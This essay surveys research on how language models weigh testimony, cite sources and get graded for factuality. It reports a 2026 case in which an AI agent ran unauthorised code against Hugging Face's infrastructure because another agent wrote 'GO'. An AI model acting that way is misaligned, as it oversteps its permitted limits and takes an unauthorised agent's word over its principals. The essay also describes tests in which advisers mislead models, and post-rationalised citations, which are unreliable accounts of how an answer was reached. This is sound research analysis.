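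Asking the models to evaluate the sources critically made almost no difference. The researchers also tried a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. They describe the result as "blanket skepticism", because whenever the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics on a model, it also reduced the influence of valid ones to some degree. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, on which the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. But developers can write such a checklist only if they know the flaws in advance.

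### Written notices and direct observation

People need testimony less when they can observe something for themselves. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give observation priority over testimony. Its definition of hallucination requires a known true state, so it used simulated settings in which a program tracks the state of everything. Some of the tests take place in gridworlds, simple game maps with doors, keys, fire and water. The model reads a description of what a character has seen and answers questions about it. The maps may also contain notice boards and signposts, and if these conflict with what the character has seen, the correct answer is the one that matches the observation.

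In one level, a signpost bears three false statements about the room it stands in, and even strong models partly deferred to it. Liu and colleagues conclude that models consistently favour written testimony over direct observation. They also cite a level in which the character sets off a chain of three events with permanent effects. Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of the questions wrong without a notice board and 42.0% wrong with one that correctly stated the rule.

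This second result is poor evidence of too much trust in testimony, because the board was accurate and a model that believed it should have made fewer mistakes. Another version of the level has a board that misstates the rule. Comparing all three versions is a better test, because trust in the board should lower the error rate when the board is right and raise it when the board is wrong.

| Model | No board | Accurate board | False board |
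|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 18.8% | 13.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 42.0% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and o3 fit this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the accurate board than with the false one. It may have misread the rule, or the extra text may have distracted it from working out what would happen. Of the 15 models and settings tested, the accurate board raised the error rate in five, lowered it in eight and made no difference in two.

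A chess test gives cleaner evidence. Each model received a diagram of the board and, in some trials, a one-line record of the same position with two pieces swapped. The false record raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at about 33%. The two most accurate models thus gave the record a little weight even though the diagram showed it was wrong.

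These models, though, also receive their observations as text. For a person, seeing a room and reading a sign are different experiences, but the model gets a description of the room and the words on the sign in the same input. It can give more weight to the description only if it has learned that the description comes from the game and the sign from somebody who might be mistaken.

### Advisers and users who want something

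Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe a real case in which an AI agent wrongly trusted another agent's message. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no power to authorise anything, then wrote "GO" on their shared message board, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran the unauthorised code.

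The researchers then ran their own tests on six recent models. The models had to find a safe download among websites that included real malware, choose the best offer among online listings that included a real scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser, with access to the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

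When asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the models gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. They often recognized bad advice when asked about it, but otherwise still followed it. There were only 24 tasks, so the averages are more reliable than any single model's results.

A sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success under misleading advice by 18 points. The researchers also built a program around the model that raised it by 36. The program asks the model separately what the adviser recommends, how good that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. From the rating v, it updates an estimate of the adviser's usefulness. For a new adviser who starts at 0.5 and gets a positive rating, the new estimate is

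0.5 + v² ÷ 4.

The program follows the adviser only if this exceeds the model's own success rate. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would therefore reject a new adviser's suggestion unless it rated the suggestion above about 0.89. This rule is a strict form of reductionism. It lowered success under helpful advice by 17 points, compared with 16 points for the warning.

Like Hume's wise man, models sometimes trust a speaker less when the speaker has an obvious motive, even without any help. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) put GPT-6 and Claude models in the role of auditors under pressure to change an accounting estimate. The models gave in 194 times in 1,484 trials when the challenger added a neutral remark, but only 52 times in 1,484 when the challenger hinted at a promotion or a job.

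Users who disagree with a model are harder to judge, because many of them are right. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to challenge both correct and incorrect answers from seven models. The two GPT-6 models gave in to mistaken users at most 25% of the time, and noticeably more often to users who were right. Llama 3.3 gave in to both kinds of user at least 96% of the time.

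Forceful wording made little difference, though it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Citing a textbook without describing its contents made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. The researchers cited real textbooks when the user was right and invented ones when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the titles could have done better.

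A model may also be more careful when it acts than when it answers questions. The researchers had the same models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of them never made the change without verification, including Llama 3.3, which had given up nearly all its correct answers. In this task, the models could check the system's report instead of taking the user's word.

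### When wariness is worth its cost

Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if an argument or a fact survived re-examination. Llama 3.3 then gave in to 11% of mistaken users who claimed to be experts, down from 97%. But it accepted only 38% of corrections from self-described experts who were right, down from 99%.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many speakers are wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, extra wariness helps only when the share of bad advice is greater than

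loss on good advice ÷ (loss on good advice + gain on bad advice).

For Llama 3.3, the threshold is about 41%. For Robinson and colleagues' warning it is 46%, and for their program it is 32%.

Most ordinary searches probably don't return deliberately misleading pages nearly that often. If so, making these models wary of every page would make them less accurate, which supports anti-reductionists' preference for trusting by default. Reductionists' stricter rule would work better in a marketplace full of scams, or on any subject where someone gains by misleading a model. The experiments give less support to the assumption that a model will notice when it should stop trusting a source by default. Models usually respond to an explicit warning, but they often overlook signs they could have recognised.

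A model that was better at telling good reports from bad would not face the same trade-off. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this distinction when working with other models, some of which were misleading. Each model was given a history of the others' past answers, wrote a profile of how reliable each one was, and then answered a new question. Reinforcement learning rewarded intermediate steps as well as the answer. A model with four billion parameters did better with this method than one with 30 billion did without the history.

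This is what Fricker asks of a hearer who judges speakers by their record, and a fairly small model learned to do it. But the method needs a history for each source, and the Google researchers found that many web pages offer almost nothing to check. A developer could provide histories for major newspapers and reference works, but the model would still have to decide what to believe on a page by an unknown author with no history.

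## Whether a model can say where a claim came from

A model that weighs its sources well may still give the user only its conclusion. If it answers "1931", she can't tell whether the year came from a newspaper or a guess. She might find out in three ways. The model can cite a page that a search system has just given it, or recall which training document it learned the year from. If it does neither, someone else can search the training data for the documents behind the answer.

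### Citing a page the model has just read

A model that retrieves web pages has each page and its address in its input, but it can still cite a page that doesn't support its claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on researching questions on the web and writing reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the cited claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

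More searching made this worse. With at most two tool calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims had support, compared with 17% when it could make up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages. Some of the failures may also come from the grading program, which treated a link as support for all the uncited sentences before it, when the model may have meant it only for the last. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark with much higher citation accuracy, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

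Answers may also draw on pages they don't cite. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts themselves. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite. Roughly 15% to 20% or more had no support in any page the search returned. These unsupported claims were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

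### Whether the cited page produced the answer

A citation can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited page supports the claim, and faithful only if the page affected the model's answer. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that happens to support the claim. The citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

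To detect it, they took a few words from a model's answer, added them to a different page, and asked the question again. The page that supported the answer was still available, so there was no good reason to cite the altered page instead. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents. When it repeated its original statement, it cited the altered page 57% of the time if that page was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% if it was a random page.

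Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a page about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited the summary instead. It switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set about other web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers, switched about as often.

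These rates are hard to convert into the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful. The words "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a page about the Joker are weak evidence that he played the role, so citing that page isn't completely unreasonable. But a model that ignores the planted words could still be answering from memory.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters. They asked it for the capital of Uganda, supplying either a sentence that answered the question or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to start a citation. The activity at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, apparently because it registered that the same name appeared in the document. The activity at the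 answer itself was not among the most decisive influences, as one would expect it to be if the citation depended on where the answer came from.

This was a small model reading one-sentence documents. But a model that cites by matching names would tend to cite any page that mentions the right bridge, even if the page doesn't give the date. The irrelevant citation in Answer E is this kind of mistake.

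### Recalling a source from training

Without retrieval, a model can name only the sources it memorized during training. Putting web addresses in the pretraining text speeds up learning but doesn't teach a model to cite them. Khalifa and colleagues tried to teach TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to cite its sources.

The researchers wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, stating facts such as where Lora Johnston works. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued pretraining the model on the result. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and add the identifier of the document that contained the answer. The fine-tuning used only half the documents, and the main test used the other half, which the model had been trained on only in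 pretraining.

When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite the document for an individual fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47% of those. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer. Placing it only at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

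Picking the right document out of 100,000 nearly half the time is impressive, but the task was unusually simple. The sentences followed templates, each fact appeared in exactly one document, and the software prevented the model from producing an identifier that matched no document.

*CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic text, made up of 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, other web pages, scientific papers and some newly invented documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding each title to its document was no longer enough, and neither was repeating it after every fact. The model could sometimes recall the title after reading the document's own words, but it rarely connected the title with a paraphrased fact.

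The researchers therefore used language models to write practice examples in both directions. In source-to-fact examples, the question is about something in a named document. A developer could, for example, ask when the bridge opened according to a particular newspaper article. In fact-to-source examples, the question draws on passages from several documents, and the answer cites the title of the source document for each statement. The examples totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as much text as the original documents. The table shows the share of correct citations for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

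| Documents | Titles added only | With source-to-fact examples | With fact-to-source examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 26.7% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| Other web pages | 8.9% | 18.6% | 28.0% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 23.6% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 24.4% |

Fact-to-source practice helped more, probably because it closely resembles citing. Accurate answers did not guarantee correct citations. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93% for accuracy on the scientific papers but cited none of them correctly, although it also had to produce titles without a list of valid ones. In a separate run on the invented documents, Qwen's citations were still improving when the practice text reached 16 times the length of the originals.

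Even with both kinds of practice, more than two-thirds of the citations in the table were wrong. This may slightly overstate the error rate, because for the scientific papers and invented documents the graders accepted only one title, even if another document also supported the answer. But the separate run showed that the model often failed to use titles it knew. It named the right title 95% of the time when it saw the full document, and 54% of the time when it had only the question and its own answer.

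A model can also often infer a Wikipedia title from the claim itself, since the title is often just the name of the thing the claim is about. Even without the extra pretraining, 20% of the model's Wikipedia citations were correct. A model could correctly cite an article named after a bridge for the bridge's opening date without having learned the date there. This was hardly possible in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, because no other document contained the fact. On real text, a correct title shows that the model can name a document that contains the claim, but it may have learned the claim elsewhere.

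### Tracing an answer from outside

If a model's own account is unreliable, somebody can search its training data instead. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo models, covering up to 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in three main steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
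2. Keep those least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common each of their tokens is. For an average answer of 458 tokens, this leaves 23 stretches.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch and rank them by how well they fit the question and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the software has sorted the training text in advance, like a dictionary. When an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in several training documents. A user could then open one and see the original web page's address. The search recovers some of the provenance that pretraining discards, but only for developers who have kept the training data and are willing to let people search it.

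The researchers warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the answer, or even evidence for it. The words "the bridge opened in 1931" may match a page about a different bridge. And if the newspaper wrote that the mayor cut the ribbon in 1931, the tool might miss the article. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with code. With the variables renamed, OLMoTrace could still match snippets of seven tokens, but it ranked the true source of snippets longer than 15 tokens much lower than a rival method did.

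Another approach is to estimate which documents influenced the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for an eight-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of its training text. They looked for documents whose gradients pointed the same way as the answer's, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared gradients in their tag experiments. To check the estimates, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a chosen document and measured the change in the answer's probability.

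The most influential texts often did not state the fact, and a simple keyword search was more reliable at finding texts that did. Some influential texts only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common or what type of answer suits the question. In larger models and after more training, the influential texts overlapped more with the texts that stated the fact.

An answer may therefore have no single source, even when a good one was available. If a model was trained on pages stating that many bridges in the region opened around 1930, those pages could have made "1931" a more likely answer. A complete list of influences would include them, but only the newspaper gave testimony about this bridge.

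### Experts who know only at second hand

How much these failures matter depends partly on whether a speaker owes her listener more than a true, well-supported statement. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge* (2011) that experts sometimes do. In her example, Nancy, a student of the oncologist Matilda, has reviewed the test results of a patient, Derek. Nancy is reliable, and she correctly tells Matilda that Derek has pancreatic cancer but gives no details. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

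As *Knowledge and Assertion* (Anderson, 2020) explains, Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis, because it is true and she has good reason to trust Nancy. But Lackey also thinks Matilda has no right simply to assert it, because experts have responsibilities. If Derek asked what the scan showed, Matilda couldn't tell him. Her knowledge is second-hand because it rests entirely on Nancy's word, and isolated because she knows nothing else about the case that would help explain it.

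Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, think that the speaker in such cases lacks a kind of understanding, not knowledge. *Expert assertion and knowledge* rejects Lackey's argument because the division of labour in science makes such assertions "both inevitable and frequent". A physicist may have to use another laboratory's measurement without being able to explain every step behind it. But physicists usually cite the laboratory, so readers know that the measurement is someone else's.

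Suppose a man with kidney disease asks a model whether to reduce the dose of a drug. It tells him to halve it, which is what the current guideline recommends for patients like him. The model's medical knowledge is second-hand, since it has never examined anyone, but it is seldom isolated. If the man asks why, the model can probably do better than Matilda, by explaining how the kidneys remove the drug and what happens when it builds up.

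The model does worse than Matilda in other respects. She could open Derek's file, but the model may be unable to see the man's test results and so can't check that the recommendation applies to him. Its explanation might also be a post-rationalization, like a citation added to an answer it already had. A good explanation is useful to the man, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the guideline.

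Attribution would help both speakers. Matilda could say that Nancy has read the scans and thinks they show pancreatic cancer, since Matilda knows first-hand what Nancy told her, and add that she will go through the scans herself. The model could name the guideline and its year, and say which test result the dose depends on. Lackey's argument gives much less reason to cite a source for the year a bridge opened, because nobody expects someone who states the year to explain why it was 1931.

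### Forgotten sources

People forget most of their sources and still know a great deal. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France, but few remember who told them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of Sally, who read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy and has since forgotten where. Her belief still seems justified. If she had read it in a disreputable tabloid, Goldman thinks it would not be, although she might feel just as sure. On this view, whether her belief is justified still depends on how good the source was, even after she has forgotten it. A model could likewise be justified in giving Answer A without being able to name the newspaper, provided that it learned the year there.

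Attributing every claim would also make answers hard to read. Wallat and colleagues show an answer about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. It has five citation markers on the words "novel" and "the choice", but none on "three months", which is what the user asked for. A ten-sentence answer with three links per sentence would give the user 30 pages to open, and she would probably open none.

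This is a good reason not to print every source, but a system can keep a record without displaying it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to specific evidence in a structured record that also shows where sources contradict each other. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an agent should be able to explain on request what evidence and tools it used and how it chose between sources. The user would see "1931" and could ask how the system arrived at it.

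### When a source is discredited

Suppose the newspaper discovers that one of its reporters invented opening dates, including the one for this bridge. The newspaper's and website's reports together had given 1931 a probability of 86%. The newspaper's report is no longer evidence of the date, and the website's favours 1934 by 1.5 to 1, so the probability of 1931 falls to 40%. A system that had kept both reports with their sources could redo the calculation, but one that had kept only "1931, 86%" could not, because that number doesn't show how much of it came from the newspaper.

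A record of where each claim came from also limits the damage from false ones. If a system holds dates for 10,000 bridges and 400 of them came from this reporter, the developer can recheck only those 400. Without the record, the developer would have to recheck all 10,000, throw out good dates along with bad ones, or leave the false dates in place. The record makes a search index fairly easy to correct. A model that learned the dates in training is harder to correct, but the developer at least knows which dates to test.

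Knowing the source also helps the user. If the model's answer included the newspaper as the source for the bridge's opening in 1931, she may hear about the scandal involving the reporter and check the year before putting it on a plaque. If the answer gave only "1931", she has no reason to connect the scandal with her bridge.

Unfaithful citations do the most harm when a developer needs to withdraw every claim that depends on a bad source, because the developer has to know where the model actually learned each claim. Suppose the model learned a date from the newspaper but cites an encyclopedia entry that gives the date correctly. The user can still verify the date, just as a scholar can remember a fact and then find a good reference for it. But a developer who relied on such citations to find every claim that depended on the reporter would miss this date. The developer would also miss other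 dates from the newspaper that the model attributed to encyclopedia entries that were wrong or didn't exist.

### When to name the source

A model can usually state a claim without naming a source if the claim would still be well supported without its best source. Suppose three newspapers, each right 90% of the time, independently report that the bridge opened in 1931, and the only other possibility is 1934. Starting from even odds, their reports favour 1931 by 729 to 1. If one of them proved worthless, the odds would still be 81 to 1, or about 99%, so the model can just say "1931". If its only sources are the newspaper and the website, the answer would change without the newspaper. The model should then attribute 1931 to the newspaper, and mention the website's date if the user is ordering a plaque.

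This rule would let a model state most common knowledge without attribution, as people do. It would require attribution for much news, most statistics, and anything that many pages have copied from one report. Medical advice needs a source even when several guidelines agree, because guidelines change and the patient may have to show the advice to a doctor.

An attribution can also be false. A model working from memory may give the right year but name the wrong newspaper as its source. In Huang and colleagues' main tests, more than two-thirds of the citations given from memory named the wrong document. When a claim needs a source and the model has only its memory, it should look the claim up. If it can't, it is better to say that it doesn't know where it learned the date than to supply a plausible name.

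## What graders check a claim against

The references that graders use usually rest on testimony too. For example, nobody who grades language models today saw the bridge open in 1931, so they have to rely on a source for the date. A source may be wrong, omit the fact being checked, or conflict with another source.

### Answer keys

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions with one accepted answer each. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers made the answer key. One annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' pages came from at least two websites.

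Two people seldom misread a page in the same way, so this procedure catches most careless mistakes. It is less likely to catch mistakes in the pages themselves. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and the second website may have copied from it. Most of the test's answers therefore depend largely on the word of Wikipedia's volunteer editors and the publications they cite.

When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers found real problems with 2.8% of them. Some questions were ambiguous, and on others reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. The true error rate could be higher, because a third annotator who trusts the same mistaken page will agree with the key. A model that reports both of Nixon's dates would still be marked wrong, since the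 grading rules reject any answer that contradicts the key, even with a hedge.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the test to 1,000 questions and corrected some of the answers. They first removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also dropped about 800 questions because the publishers of the reference pages had restricted how AI developers may use their sites. After balancing the topics, they compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They also set an accepted range for numerical answers. For example, any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is correct for Lilongwe, Malawi. The ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

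The 12% is not directly comparable with the original estimate of about 3%, because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that leading models got wrong. This tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, since a wrong key makes a right answer look wrong. If 3% of keys are wrong and models answer half of the other questions correctly, keeping only the questions they appear to miss raises the share of wrong keys to about 6%.

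Removing disputed questions makes the scores fairer, but it also removes the cases where a model has to choose between sources. A model could get a perfect score without anyone learning whether it would give the newspaper's date for the bridge or the website's.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer test of models' factual recall, requires Wikipedia to explicitly support every answer in its key because its developers, like Bang and colleagues, assume that models were trained on Wikipedia. The test can't detect an error that a model learned from Wikipedia, because the key would contain the same error.

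Checking claims against experts instead of Wikipedia does not solve the problem. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others and planted errors in four-fifths of them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

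The researchers then let AI agents challenge the specialists' labels. An agent had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether its case was better than the recorded reason for the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. As in anti-reductionism, people accept a label by default but revise it when someone produces a defeater. But if every agent relied on the same mistaken page as the specialist, none would challenge the label.

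### Wikipedia as the reference for long answers

Most methods for grading long answers descend from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits a response into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. On biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. Min and colleagues define the score relative to a source that users consider trustworthy, rather than as a measure of truth, and they assume that the source does not contradict itself.

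Wikipedia sometimes contains errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by Perplexity's search assistant that annotators had marked as unsupported. One was that the film *Kick* had brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for new directors. Wikipedia contained that sentence, with a citation to a news article that did not support it, and a table that correctly listed a single award. The annotators rejected the claim, but a program that retrieved only the sentence would have approved it, because the error was already in Wikipedia.

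Seven of the 30 claims failed because Wikipedia did not mention something the researchers thought it would have mentioned if it were true. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), and another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. These omissions are not equally informative. Suppose a claim has probability p before anyone looks, the article would mention it with probability m if it were true, and the article contains no false claims of this kind. If the article leaves the claim out, its probability becomes

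p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)].

Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true before a grader checks Wikipedia and finds no mention of it. If the claim is that an actress appeared in a notable film, and Wikipedia lists 95% of her notable films, the probability falls to about 17%. If the claim is that an actor made a donation, and Wikipedia records only 10% of actors' donations, the probability is still about 78%. A grader that marks both claims as unsupported treats one that is probably false the same as one that is probably true.

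### Checking claims by web search

A search engine covers far more than Wikipedia. SAFE, a grading program from 2024, has a language model split a response into facts, search the web for each one and judge whether the results support it, as *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises. Nobody chooses the sources in advance. The verdict depends on which pages the search engine ranks highly and how the model reads them.

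*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two errors by SAFE, which reads only the short extracts on the search results page. SAFE rejected a true claim because the extracts did not clearly support it. It also accepted the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after several searches returned the same misleading extracts. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also gave too much weight to repeated text.

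*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes FActScore, SAFE and their successor VeriScore as the standard for long answers. VeriScore picks out only claims that can be verified. Another successor, FaStFact, reads longer passages instead of extracts. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group related claims, decide what to search for and reuse what it finds, which takes about a fifth as many searches as the rival that uses the fewest. Researchers now use this kind of grading routinely. In *DailyReport* (2026), for example, Han, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check the claims of 17 search systems on the web, and the best, GPT-5.4 with search, scored 0.835 out of 1 for factuality. The improvements to these graders mostly concern how they find and read pages, and much less how they decide which pages to believe.

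Search-based graders also commonly treat a claim they can't confirm as if it were false. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* measured this effect in VeriScore. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore had been right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a grader with this record accepts 40 of a response's 100 claims, about 39 of those have support, but so do about 21 of the 60 it rejects. The response scores 40% even though about 60% of its claims are supported.

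The same researchers checked claims in biographies against each person's own Wikipedia article instead of the web. Scores for long answers fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the training methods changed. *FactAlign* (2024) reported very little effect from replacing Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE, but it searched Wikipedia on a range of topics, and its evidence was a correlation of 0.93 between the numbers of supported claims under the two versions. A high correlation doesn't rule out a large drop in scores, because two graders can rank responses almost identically while one consistently finds less support.

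When web pages disagree, most of these programs have to choose between "supported" and "not supported". *OpenFC* (2026) adds a verdict of "conflicting evidence" for cases in which credible sources materially disagree. Nixon's retirement date would be one such case. The program still has to decide which sources are credible, and its instructions do not list any.

### Whether the cited pages deserve belief

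A grader can check whether the cited pages support an answer without checking whether those pages are credible. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They asked four assistants about each of 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They wrote some questions as a person checking the claim and others as a person who already believed it. To judge the cited websites, they mainly used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 sites, and they left unrated sites out of the citation percentages. A language model then checked whether the cited pages supported each factual claim in the answers.

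| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Claims that a cited page supports | Claims that a credible cited page supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

The percentages for non-credible sites are small, but an answer often has many citations. About 14% of GPT-4o's conversations and 15% of GPT-5's included at least one disinformation source. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants together cited about 130 such sources, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible site, but when it did, such sites supported about 60% of the factual claims in the answer. Such an answer would pass an ordinary citation check, because the cited pages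 do contain what the assistant took from them.

Some of these citations may be harmless, since an assistant can link to a propaganda site to show where a false claim started. The assistants are also from 2025, and GPT-5 already did better when it reasoned before answering, with 86% of its citations going to credible sites, compared with 70% when it didn't. But the system selected when to reason and reasoned in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions in those conversations may have differed from the rest.

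More recent work also scores credibility separately. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against Google results and uses the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for a second score. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking program that labels each source as reliable, unreliable, satirical or uncertain before using it, and tests the program against verdicts from Snopes, a fact-checking website. If Snopes were wrong about a claim, a correct verdict from the program would be marked wrong. Relying on a rating service or a fact-checker thus raises the old question of how to check a witness's reliability, and Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may have regional or cultural biases.

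### A list fixed in advance

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, decided which websites could settle a claim before they searched for evidence. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question is whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Only pages from 1,397 approved domains can settle a claim. Each of the four groups on the list relies on vetting by somebody other than the researchers:

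- domains that the Japanese registry issues only to verified organisations, such as government bodies, universities and companies
- 73 media organisations that belong to Japan's association of newspaper publishers and editors
- 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia had cited at least twice in articles on politics, incidents, disasters and elections.

Niwa and colleagues left out blogs because readers often can't tell who wrote them or who takes editorial responsibility. They also excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have revealed the verdict.

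For each claim, three annotators read the same set of up to ten pages. They marked 49% of the claims as supported and 13% as refuted. For another 29% they did not find enough information, and the rest were not claims that anyone could judge true or false. If only one annotator found evidence, that annotator's label was used. If annotators disagreed about whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, the majority decided. Every label has a date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change.

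The list selects sources for accountability, which is close to what defenders of the assurance view ask of a speaker, but it does not measure how reliable those sources are. A company's website can settle a claim about the company's own product. Stock exchange rules discourage false statements there, but Hume would still count the company as a witness who stands to gain. The list also covers whole web domains, so an out-of-date leaflet on a ministry's website counts as much as the ministry's latest statistics.

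### Credible people outside the list

A list of approved sources can shut out people who know better than the institutions on it. Suppose a newspaper says that a bridge opened in 1948, and a local historian posts on her blog a photograph of the opening ceremony's programme, dated 1947. A grader that accepts only the newspaper will mark "1947" as false. A model trained on such grades will learn to repeat 1948, and people who rely on the model will write more pages with the wrong year. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credit than she deserves, and an approved list can have much the same effect without anyone being prejudiced.

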